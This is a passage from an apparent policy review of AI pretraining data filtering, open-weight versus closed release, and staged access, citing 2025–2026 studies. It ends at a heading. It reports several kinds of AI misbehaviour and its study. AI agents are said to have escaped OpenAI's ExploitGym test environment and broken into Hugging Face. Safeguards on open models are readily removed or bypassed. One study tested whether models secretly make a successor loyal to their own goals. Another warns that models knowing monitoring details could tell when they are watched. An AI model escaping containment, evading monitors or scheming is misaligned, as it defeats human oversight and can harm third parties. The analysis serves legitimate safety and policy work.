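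The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested the released model in simulated company networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5, the June 2026 version of the model that Anthropic restricts. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) gives the details. On one network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, but ten attempts are too few to show which is better. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. A successful attack cost about $42. The networks had no human defenders, so these results may not apply to a company that monitors its systems.

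AISI tested only the released model, so its results show how much ability the model had left, but not how much the filter had removed. Moonshot had made the model somewhat less able to attack, but the model refused none of the testers' tasks, so they did not have to modify or trick it.

It is unclear whether fine-tuning would restore the missing 9.5 points, because Moonshot's comparison did not include retraining the released model. An outside researcher could fine-tune the public weights on security tasks, but would need the unfiltered version to know when the lost ability had returned. It would probably return easily, because the released model keeps whatever K3 learned in pretraining and already has the general skill, so the training would only have to fill in the specialised part. Even so, fine-tuning would hardly be worth the effort for most attackers.

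Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid releasing open weights that were better at hacking than any model already available. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Martin's report fits this claim, since two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest network and neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 could.

The filter's effect looks smaller when Moonshot's model is compared with other open models. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scores 85.7% on the internal test. The unfiltered version of Moonshot's model would have beaten that by 4.8 points, and the released version falls 4.7 points short. The filter therefore kept the best freely available score on this test from rising by about five points, which is a real effect but gives defenders very little extra time. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison.

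### Models that read genomes and proteins

Some biological models learn from genetic or protein sequences the way language models learn from text. Evo 2, an open-weight example, learned from genomes, but its developers deliberately excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. This makes it a convenient test case for filtering. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) used Evo 2 to examine how well such an exclusion remains effective after further training.

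Filtering might work especially well on biological sequence data, because databases normally record which organism each entry comes from. Developers can use those records to sort the data, rather than relying on an error-prone classifier to judge whether, say, a web page about vaccines contains something dangerous.

Data filtering can fall short even when the labels are good. Maiwald and colleagues' protein models did not train on any viral proteins, but larger versions still got better at predictions about them, presumably because viral proteins obey the same chemistry as all others. General knowledge supplied part of the ability, as it did with hacking, and fine-tuning that took little compute restored the rest.

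For an open-weight model of this type, a filter therefore mostly keeps the ability from people who lack the data or expertise to retrain the model. Those people would also find it hard to use, since it outputs sequences and predictions rather than plain-language instructions. A developer worried about misuse by experts needs to control access to the weights, the sensitive data or both.

### When toxic text makes a model easier to correct

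Developers also filter data to influence how a model behaves. Many remove abusive posts, hoping the model will not learn to be abusive. When O'Brien and colleagues compared two small models, they found hints that this filtering can backfire.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested data filtering directly. They trained versions of a one-billion-parameter model on the same clean web text, adding between 0 and 25% text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. They then scored the toxicity of each model's writing from 0 to 100, first after pretraining and then after various corrections.

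| Correction | Clean data only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Before any correction, the model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the one trained without them. It was less toxic after each correction, though fine-tuning on good answers made little difference. The benefit of steering, which shifts the model's internal signals away from the pattern associated with toxic text as it generates a response, began to shrink once forum posts made up more than about 10% of the training data.

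The proposed explanation is that a network has fewer internal dimensions than concepts, so concepts have to share dimensions, and changing one concept disturbs others. Li and colleagues treat each concept as a direction and measure its largest overlap with any other concept (the absolute cosine similarity), from 0 for none to 1 for complete. In a toy network with 12 concepts and four dimensions, at least one pair of concepts must overlap by 0.43 or more. A concept that was rare in the training data overlapped more than the others did, and its overlap fell as the researchers added examples of it. A model trained on plenty of abusive text can apparently store abuse more separately, so the developer can suppress it with less damage to everything else.

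Strong steering made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, and its predictions worsened more than the clean model's did. A fairer comparison uses settings that do similar damage to each model, and at those settings the 4chan model is still less toxic, with a score of 8.2 against 19.8.

The result is a good reason not to delete toxic text automatically, but it applies mainly to closed models. Whoever runs the model has to apply the steering or write the instruction, so a person who downloads the weights can leave both out and have the model that scores 49.5 instead of the one that scores 41.4. The result also doesn't imply that a developer should leave in instructions for making weapons. Adults already know how to be rude, so a model's knowledge of abuse adds no danger as long as the model doesn't act on it. The experiment was also small, and the best share of toxic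 text for a large model could be quite different from 10%.

### Adding texts about well-behaved AI

The web contains a lot of writing, from science fiction to safety research, about AI systems that deceive or overthrow people. A model trained on it might learn that AIs behave this way. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with models of 6.9 billion parameters, using the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* as the baseline.

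A second model was trained on data with most discussion of AI removed, about 9% of the documents. Two others were trained on the ordinary data plus a set of artificial documents, such as news stories, research papers and film plots, which made up roughly 1% of the total. In one set, AI systems in difficult situations behaved badly, and in the other they behaved well, often after considering the alternative.

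The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own goals. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action, the one that went against what its developers wanted. The added documents covered situations like those in the first column of results but not those in the second.

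| Training data | Situations covered by the added texts | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Texts about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Texts about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI from the training data helped, but adding examples of well-behaved AI helped far more, and doing both worked about as well as adding examples alone. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered training data didn't cover the situations the model was tested on, so the model had no examples of good or bad behavior to copy.

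The ordinary model's 45% is close to the 50% that random choice would give, so it had almost no preference between the options. The new texts gave it a strong preference for the good option, rather than correcting a model that was already scheming. Some of this effect may have come from practice on the tested situations, since about 2,800 documents were written for each situation in the first column. The results in the second column ease that concern, though the same AI model wrote both sets of questions in the same style.

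The advantage lasted through post-training. After the researchers trained all the models to be good assistants and added a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose badly 34% of the time, while the model given good examples did so 9% of the time. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI now did better than the ordinary one. This resembles the 4chan result, and Tice and colleagues offer the same kind of explanation, that post-training can correct a behaviour more easily if the model already represents it clearly.

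Developers also have more freedom over when to add texts than when to filter. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the good examples only in the last 1% of the base model's training, so a developer can try this on an existing model and try again if it goes wrong. But the added texts lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points, compared with about one point for the filter. The researchers trained each model only once, so part of these differences may be due to chance.

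*Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer for policy readers, suggests that good behaviour learned this early may be harder to remove from an open-weight model. That is possible, and the effect survived further training on harmless data. But Tice and colleagues also found that the good examples did not stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad data, so someone with the weights could probably still make a badly behaved model. Picking the better of two written options is also much easier than behaving well through days of work with real tools, and models of this size cannot do such work at all.

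To shape a model's conduct, a developer should usually think first about what training data to add. Details of how developers monitor a model's reasoning are an exception, because they are facts rather than skills. Tice and colleagues point out that a model that has read these details might use them to work out when developers are watching. The details appear in few documents, and almost no user needs a model to know them, so they are good candidates for removal.

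### Do quiz scores predict anything that matters?

Much of the case for filtering depends on multiple-choice quizzes, which don't directly measure how much a model would help an attacker. Quiz scores could overstate or understate the safety benefit of filtering. A model that fails the quiz might still help a novice interpret a document from the web. Losing a few facts might also hinder an attacker more than the score suggests, if the attacker's project depends on those facts.

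Defenders of filtering can reply that a quiz is a reasonable measure of facts, which are what a filter removes, and that a safe test of the real task is often impossible in biology. But researchers can test hacking safely by letting a model attack a simulated network. Judging a hacking filter by a quiz on security terms would be a mistake, because a model could fail the quiz and still be able to hack.

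Moonshot's test comes much closer to what an attacker does, and other developers should copy its comparison of two versions of one model, as Maier also proposes. The test would be even more convincing if the developer gave both versions a search tool, fine-tuned both on relevant material, and let an outside body choose the tasks. If the difference between the versions disappears under those conditions, the filter protects against little more than careless users.

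### What scientists and defenders lose

When data filtering weakens a model's abilities, it does so for legitimate users as well as attackers. If K3.1 Pro fails to exploit software flaws twice as often, it also fails twice as often for a company that wants to know whether a flaw in its own software is serious. Moonshot itself argues that open models can help organisations check old programs that rarely get a security review. In biology, filtering hurts people who study the organisms the developer is worried about. This loss may not show up in general science tests, because they average over many subjects.

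The developer of a closed model can solve this by giving vetted scientists a fuller version. But a laboratory that chose an open model because its data must stay in the building could not use a version that runs only on the developer's servers.

Scientists could also restore the knowledge themselves by fine-tuning, but the easier that is, the less the filter protects against a trained attacker. A filter that is easy to undo stops mainly novices. It may still be worth having, since there are far more novices than experts. Making it harder to undo would hinder scientists more, so a developer shouldn't claim both little harm to science and strong protection against experts.

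Wider filters make this trade-off worse. Their protection is more durable, but they also deny knowledge to many more people who pose no danger. For a skill such as hacking, there may be no acceptable width for the filter.

### Political censorship

*Position* warns that governments could use filters for censorship. This warning carries more weight because filtering removes facts, such as historical events, more effectively than it removes skills.

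The paper gives evidence that such censorship has begun. Chinese rules from 2023 require the output of AI services to reflect "socialist core values". According to press reports it cites, Chinese companies filter out problematic information and build lists of forbidden keywords, and the Communist Party's newspaper has been preparing a collection of approved text for training. Censorship can also spread abroad unintentionally. Some Western models give censored answers to prompts in simplified Chinese because the available text in that language has already passed through the state's controls.

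One reply is that censors have easier methods, which they would keep using even if safety researchers stopped publishing on filtering. *Position* itself rates pretraining filters as the most demanding method, since they require access to the whole training process and much computing power and expertise. Training a finished model to refuse is easier. China's internet regulator reportedly makes companies prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that their models must decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party.

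That reply is correct about the present but doesn't address why a censor would want to use filtering. When a model refuses a question, the user learns that there is something it won't discuss, and may get an answer by rewording the question or, with open weights, by retraining the model. A model that was never trained on text about an event just seems not to know much history. Filtering is useful against weapons because it resists tricks and retraining, and that would make it useful to a censor too.

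In their paper, Ball and Hackemann ask for competition between models from different developers, better audits and public education. They do not want alignment research to stop. Competition is probably the most effective of these measures, because a reader who can compare several models will notice when one lacks information the others have. An auditor can look for gaps the same way, by asking many models about events that governments would like people to forget. Neither check requires a developer to reveal a list of dangerous virology papers.

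## Choosing between open and closed release

Filtering training data limits what a model knows, but the developer still has to decide who can have access to the finished weights. Keeping the weights private lets the developer continue supervising the model after release. The developer permanently loses that ability by publishing them, but open release has benefits that a closed model cannot easily provide.

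### What the developer keeps and loses

Two common arrangements fall between a closed service and public weights. Hosted fine-tuning lets customers train the model further on the developer's servers, and a restricted download gives the weights only to approved users.

| Control | Hosted service | Hosted fine-tuning | Restricted download | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Developer can log requests | Developer can log requests and inspect training data | Developer depends on what users report | Developer sees only what people make public |
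| Request screening | Applies to everyone | Applies to everyone | Each user decides | Each user decides |
| Bans | Take effect at once | Take effect at once | Stop future downloads only | Have no effect on existing copies |
| Repairs | Reach everyone | Reach everyone, though customers may have to repeat their fine-tuning | Reach known users who agree to update | Reach only people who choose to update |
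| Withdrawal | Possible | Possible | Developer can demand deletion but hardly check it | Impossible |

These controls are more useful together than separately. A developer who notices a new pattern of abuse in the logs can screen for it, ban the accounts and watch for the same people coming back. When the weights are public, the developer usually doesn't learn of the abuse. Tse and colleagues suggest looking for indirect signs, such as modified copies on public websites and abuse of similar hosted models, but they accept that much abuse will stay hidden.

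Removing a downloaded model's trained refusals takes some skill, but Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can do it and share the result for ordinary users to download. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, count thousands of models with their safeguards removed on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, including hundreds made from OpenAI's gpt-oss. A developer should therefore assume that anyone who wants a version without refusals will find one.

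Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has fewer protections as a download than as a service. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), the company added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the protection from that training. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so independent replication would be useful.

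Hosting websites have a little of the control that the developer gives up, because they can take down harmful versions of a model. But Casper and colleagues note that the websites struggle to find these among so many models, and people who upload modified versions often drop the original conditions of use.

A restricted download can also turn into an open one. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had posted the files publicly online, and Meta could not recall them. A developer who approves downloads one by one should therefore test the model as if the weights will eventually become public.

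### The case for open weights

A company that controls access to its model can ban criminals, but it can also ban competitors, raise its prices or cut off a whole country. Someone who has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the developer later decides. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing concentrated power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

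Open weights let many people use a model, but training a leading one still takes a large company, which can stop publishing its weights at any time. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese and that the best of them trail closed models by only a few months. A business that switches to a Chinese model to avoid depending on an American company will depend on a Chinese one for its next upgrade, although it can keep using the version it has.

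Similarly, open models only partly avoid a single point of failure. A hospital with its own copy of a model can keep working if the developer's service breaks down or the developer goes bankrupt. But if hundreds of products use the same open model, they all inherit its flaws, and each product's maker has to install the fix separately.

Privacy is a more straightforward benefit of open release. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patients' records or unpublished designs to anyone else. It can also use the model offline or fine-tune it for a language that large companies neglect.

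Open models are often cheaper to use too, since there is no fee per request, but the user has to supply the computing power. Some models run on a personal device, but the strongest need specialised hardware, so mainly organisations with their own servers can realistically run them privately. The size of the economic benefit is unclear. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of it, so they inferred a likely benefit from research on open-source software and open science.

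Open weights can also help defenders when a closed model would refuse them. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. *Media Monitor* reports that Hugging Face used an open model to analyse the attack because its questions triggered closed models' security filters. An investigator has to ask many of the same questions as an attacker, so a filter that checks only the question will block both.

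This is probably the best concrete example of open weights helping defenders, but the company might have done equally well with a closed model if the developer had already approved the company for security work. That approval has to come before an attack, because a company can't wait for it during an emergency. It also has to extend to small organisations that nobody considered important targets.

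### Research that has depended on open weights

Safety researchers need a model's weights mainly to look at its internal signals, or to change the model and see what happens. An ordinary hosted service doesn't let them do either.

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines, credits open weights with much of what researchers know about the weakness of trained refusals. Outsiders had to study and modify models directly to show that refusals are a thin layer over a model's other abilities. That knowledge also matters for closed models, because their developers use similar training.

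Casper and colleagues also cite DeepSeek's release of R1, a Chinese reasoning model, which let independent researchers examine a model close to the best of its day. Several data-filtering studies also relied on earlier open releases. The team that tested texts about well-behaved AI, for instance, started from a model that O'Brien and colleagues had published, so it did not have to train a comparable one.

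The winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. Thinking Machines also mentions gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of models that check whether text breaks a given policy. OpenAI built these from its own gpt-oss, so it didn't need public weights, but other companies do need them to adapt and run the safeguard models.

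Open weights also make it possible to repeat a study. A company can change a hosted model without telling anyone, and then nobody can check an earlier result on the same model. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) uses only open-weight models for this reason.

Some of this work requires access to the weights, but the weights don't have to be public. Thinking Machines recommends that developers let approved researchers examine closed models on secure machines. However, the developer would then choose its own critics and could end their access. Losing access also concerns researchers who rely on foreign models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, says in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that being cut off from Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research."

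To find out what a model learned from a particular set of documents, a researcher needs the training data and code as well as the weights, which is why O'Brien and colleagues trained their own models.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

The argument became a public dispute in July 2026, after Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as leading American models. The Trump administration was considering action against Chinese open models, and technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI.

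Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not sign the letter. In a reply published three days later, he wrote that his company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He also thought that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would achieve little, because attacks are unlikely to come from legitimate American businesses.

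Both sides also say the law should deal with improper distillation. The signatories defend distillation as a normal technique and want action only against unlawful copying, but Amodei wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation by Chinese companies. They disagree most clearly about safeguards and who gains from wide access.

The signatories argue that open weights let a broad community examine models, find their weaknesses and develop safeguards. They compare this to open-source software, where many people look for and fix flaws. Amodei replies that open weights do not "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop, and that the opposite is at least as likely. The signatories had made a somewhat weaker claim than the one he rejects, writing only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety.

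The research described above supports the signatories on one point, since outsiders with open weights have found weaknesses that developers needed to know about. But the comparison with software fails because the person who has to apply a fix may not want it. A company that runs a web server wants to install a security patch to protect itself, whereas a person who uses a model to attack others has no reason to install better refusals. Open weights therefore help researchers learn how to build safeguards, but developers who keep their models closed are best placed to enforce them.

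The two sides mostly have different dangers in mind when they discuss the balance between attackers and defenders. The signatories discuss cybersecurity, where attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need comparable models to find and repair their weaknesses. Amodei's main example is biology. He fears a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case, as the development and distribution of COVID-19 vaccines showed.

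Both could be right, because the signatories' argument is strongest for well-run software companies and weakest for biological weapons. A software company can use a model to find a flaw, fix it and send the fix to every customer within days. Nobody can distribute immunity to a new virus that fast, however many laboratories have the model. Even in cybersecurity, defenders' advantage depends on how quickly people install fixes, and an attacker with the same model can search for systems that nobody has updated.

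Amodei wants to answer such questions with rigorous pre-release tests, which he would make mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. These tests would settle only part of the disagreement, because they can measure how well a model carries out cyberattacks but not how long a hospital will take to update its software.

Even a rule with the same pass mark for every model would be harder for open models to meet. A tester has to assume that attackers will remove an open model's safeguards, whereas the developer of a closed model can count its filters and user bans as protection. This may be the right way to measure risk, but supporters of open models have reason to worry that such a rule would amount to a partial ban.

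### Commercial interests

Nearly everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain if customers had fewer free alternatives. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, was among those who accused it of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei acknowledged that a ban on Chinese models would shield American AI companies from competition but denied that this was his aim.

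The signatories have commercial interests in open models. Nvidia sells the chips people use to run them, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers for the same purpose. Many of the smaller signatories build products on open models and would face higher costs without them. Microsoft also organised the letter (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

OpenAI has interests on both sides because it sells closed models and has released open ones. Axios described it as aligned with Anthropic in warning policymakers about powerful open models, but it signed the letter after first staying out, as did Google. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that before OpenAI signed, its president, Greg Brockman, had told journalists only that the company believes in access and that more models are a good thing.

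Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow. That seems fair, but a claim can serve a company's interests and still be true. Each side's concessions against its own interest are more informative. The signatories admit that modified versions of an open model are hard to trace or reverse, and Amodei admits that harmless open models benefit everyone.

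### Testing a model before opening it

A developer who plans to publish weights should test modified versions like those attackers could make, because these may answer dangerous requests that the released version refuses. OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss is still the most detailed public example. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

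OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether attackers could fine-tune the model to "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's own rules require stronger safeguards. In biology, "High" capability means being able to give novices meaningful help towards making a known biological threat. The model card also addresses whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

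Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had expert staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing power but could not build such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they made a version that no longer refused requests, then trained one copy further on biology, with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles. They compared the results with other open models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High.

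The biology version improved substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four internal tests and scored lower on the other three. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On outside tests by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

Further training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. The model failed every task in simulated computer networks unless the researchers gave it hints, often because it managed its time badly or gave up too early. The researchers estimated it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker studying a copy of a program in private might be able to make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

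OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the modified versions of gpt-oss did not reach the High level, and the company published the weights. The comparison with other open models was conservative because the researchers had trained only gpt-oss for the tests. The other models might have scored higher with similar training, and gpt-oss would then have stood out less.

However, the study may have underestimated the absolute danger. The researchers used fairly small training datasets and simple tools, and they did not restore the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Attackers can also apply methods invented years later to the same weights. The biology version roughly matched o3, and OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so the margin below that level may have been small.

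Özcan and colleagues criticise OpenAI for judging gpt-oss partly by whether it was substantially more dangerous than existing models. They call this a moving target and object that the company applied its own rules without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests.

The moving-target complaint applies less to OpenAI's first question, because the High threshold stays the same no matter how many dangerous models other companies publish. But OpenAI wrote the threshold and can change it. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases. A sounder standard would require a model to pass both tests, with someone outside the company setting the absolute limit.

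Thinking Machines has since run a similar but less demanding exercise for its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release, which is better than relying mainly on the developer's own staff. The company also made versions that complied with harmful requests, and found that they gave no new help with weapons or hacking. But it doesn't describe training those versions to become better at biology or hacking, as OpenAI did, so the result is weaker evidence about what a well-funded attacker could do. The company's conclusion that Inkling would add no material risk beyond existing open models is open to the same criticism about moving standards.

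### A procedure for deciding

Several groups have proposed middle positions between publishing every model and publishing none. Özcan and colleagues would base access on how safe a developer can show a model to be. Most models would remain open. If a model exceeded a risk threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Others could work with the model in a protected environment without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

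Tse and colleagues offer the most detailed procedure in their 2026 framework, which Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, wrote with Z.ai. It has six stages:

1. Identify the risks. List the ways in which open release could make misuse or accidents more likely than closed release would.
2. Set thresholds. Decide which outcomes are unacceptable ("red lines") and which test results should serve as early warnings ("yellow lines").
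3. Analyse the risks. Test the most dangerous version that a well-resourced attacker could make, give auditors full access to the weights, and compare the model with existing tools. Repeat the relevant tests after any important change to the model or the release plan.
4. Evaluate the result. Place the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
5. Reduce the risk. Concentrate on measures that work before release or survive it, such as filtering the training data, and then evaluate the model again.
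6. Assign responsibility. Cover the companies that adapt or host the model as well as its developer, and publish enough documentation for outsiders to check the work.

A model crosses a threshold when the combined risk from where people will use it, who might misuse it, and what it can do exceeds what society can withstand. The same weights could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable later, once software companies have fixed their products or DNA suppliers screen orders more carefully. Thresholds should be lower for open models than for closed ones because fewer safeguards remain after release.

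| Zone | When a model belongs there | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions without safeguards | Publishes the weights with documentation and collects reports of problems |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with extra measures by the developer and hosting websites | Hosts the model, limits access to approved users or opens it in stages while assessing the weights |
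| Red | The model crosses a red line for a particular danger, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks | Suspends or postpones release and evaluates the model again |

How much testing a model needs depends on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only a simple evaluation. This spares small developers and universities burdensome testing that would do little for safety.

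The framework's main weakness is that it gives no formula for weighing the four factors, which leaves the final decision to an overall judgement. Two careful developers could put the same model in different zones, and a developer eager to publish could persuade itself that its model belongs in the green zone. Özcan and colleagues recommend shared tests and thresholds from government safety institutes, which would leave developers less discretion.

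In a framework that Z.ai helped write, Tse and colleagues use the company's GLM-5.3 as their example of a staged release. Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access and offered it through an API, and finally published the weights. A researcher at Concordia AI said they knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly delaying open weights for safety reasons. The delay was progress, but Fasano and colleagues later judged that the release had significantly increased the hacking capabilities available to malicious users, so staging had postponed that increase but not prevented it.

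The time is useful if people use it to repair software or to look for problems that would change the decision. Thinking Machines recommends choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each step, without assuming that the last step will be publication. This principle is sensible, though the company sells hosted fine-tuning and so has an interest in one of the steps it proposes. It admits it has not yet worked out what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage or what should stop it.

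A developer can decide whether to delay releasing a model's weights by comparing the harm the delay would prevent with the benefit it would forgo. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model has a serious hidden danger, which would cause 1,000 units of harm with public weights but only 50 if the developer could withdraw the model (all the numbers are invented). Publishing immediately has an expected harm of 50 units. If three months of hosted use would reveal the danger 80% of the time, waiting reduces the expected harm by 38 units, to 12. If open weights provide 10 more units of benefit a month than hosted access does, the delay forgoes 30 units of benefit, so it is worthwhile. But if hosted use would reveal the danger only half the time, perhaps because nobody looks hard for problems, waiting prevents only about 24 units of harm and the developer would do better to publish immediately.

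## Giving selected users access first

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with its language model GPT-2. It announced the model in February but published only the smallest version, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. Larger versions followed in May and August while outside researchers studied the model. OpenAI published the full version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

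By then the delay served little purpose, because two recent graduates of Brown University had trained a copy of the full model and put it online in August, about six months after the announcement. Defenders could also do little during the delay except build detectors for machine-written text. Staged access makes more sense for a model that finds flaws in software, because the first users can repair those flaws before attackers get a similar model.

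### Who gets in, and on what proof

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with the smallest version, but developers now mostly choose which users get access first. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, both OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at attacking software. The article describes these rules as permanent, so access may never open to everyone else.

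A developer who vets applicants has to check both identity and purpose. Identity is easier to check because a company can show its registration and an employee can show a passport. To prove a legitimate purpose, a security firm might show a contract with the client whose network it wants to test, and a programmer might show that they control the relevant software project. The hackers who used Claude for espionage in 2025 told it they worked for a security firm, the kind of false claim vetting should catch.

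Even good vetting can't rule out a dishonest employee or a stolen password, so the developer still has to monitor the users it admits, for example by checking whether they use the system on targets outside the agreed work.

Strict vetting turns away many defenders for each attacker it stops. Suppose 1,000 organisations apply, of which 10 are attackers and the rest are defenders (these numbers are invented). A check that rejects 90% of attackers and 5% of defenders admits one attacker and turns away about 50 defenders. A stricter check that rejects 99% of attackers and 30% of defenders would probably keep out the last attacker too, but would turn away about 300 defenders. The stricter check is worthwhile only if one attacker could do great damage before the developer noticed, so better monitoring lets the developer admit more applicants.

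### One model under two names

A company can offer the same model to the public and to selected organisations under different terms, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, announced in November 2026. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August that the previous generation's Mythos 5 was similarly Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, and that only vetted organisations could have it.

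This arrangement is cheap because the company trains only one model and can move customers between versions without retraining. The company can also loosen or tighten the public safeguards as it learns how people use the model. But the public version still has the dangerous abilities in its weights, unlike a model whose sensitive modules have been deleted. Anyone who finds a reliable way past Fable's safeguards therefore gets something close to Mythos.

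Competition may also weaken the safeguards. In June 2026 OpenAI made its own restricted security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and more permissive, as Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported. The updated model beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. Because the two models' developers sell to the same security teams, each has a reason to approve more applicants and refuse fewer requests. Some of that would help defenders, but the companies could do it without any new evidence about the risk.

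### Project Glasswing

The best-known use of staged access for defence began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic withheld the model from general sale because of its skill at writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in other software to make it do what an attacker wants. In an earlier test, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment, and partly succeeded another 29 times by gaining control of the processor's registers.

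In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that their main concern was the model's ability to turn flaws into building blocks for an attack and join these into a complete one. The company was less worried about the model finding flaws. A flaw alone may do an attacker little good, since modern software has several layers of protection and the attacker has to get through each.

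Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to a consortium of Western companies and other defenders it trusted, so they could fix flaws first. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic also wanted researchers, open-source programmers and governments to join, and it worried most about the software that runs banks, hospitals, transport and energy supplies.

Fasano and colleagues report that the participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This figure counts flaws found, but users are safer only once someone repairs a flaw and they install the repair. Some of these flaws would have been found anyway. Axios noted that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models, and that the security firm Aisle claimed its own system outperformed Mythos in several tests. The benefit of Glasswing is therefore the number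 of flaws repaired because of Mythos that attackers would otherwise have found first. That number must be well below 10,000, though it could still be large.

Rules about outside users also don't cover what happens inside the developer's company. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from ExploitGym, an environment OpenAI was using to test them. No customer had asked for the attack, so vetting customers could not have prevented it.

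### How long a lead lasts

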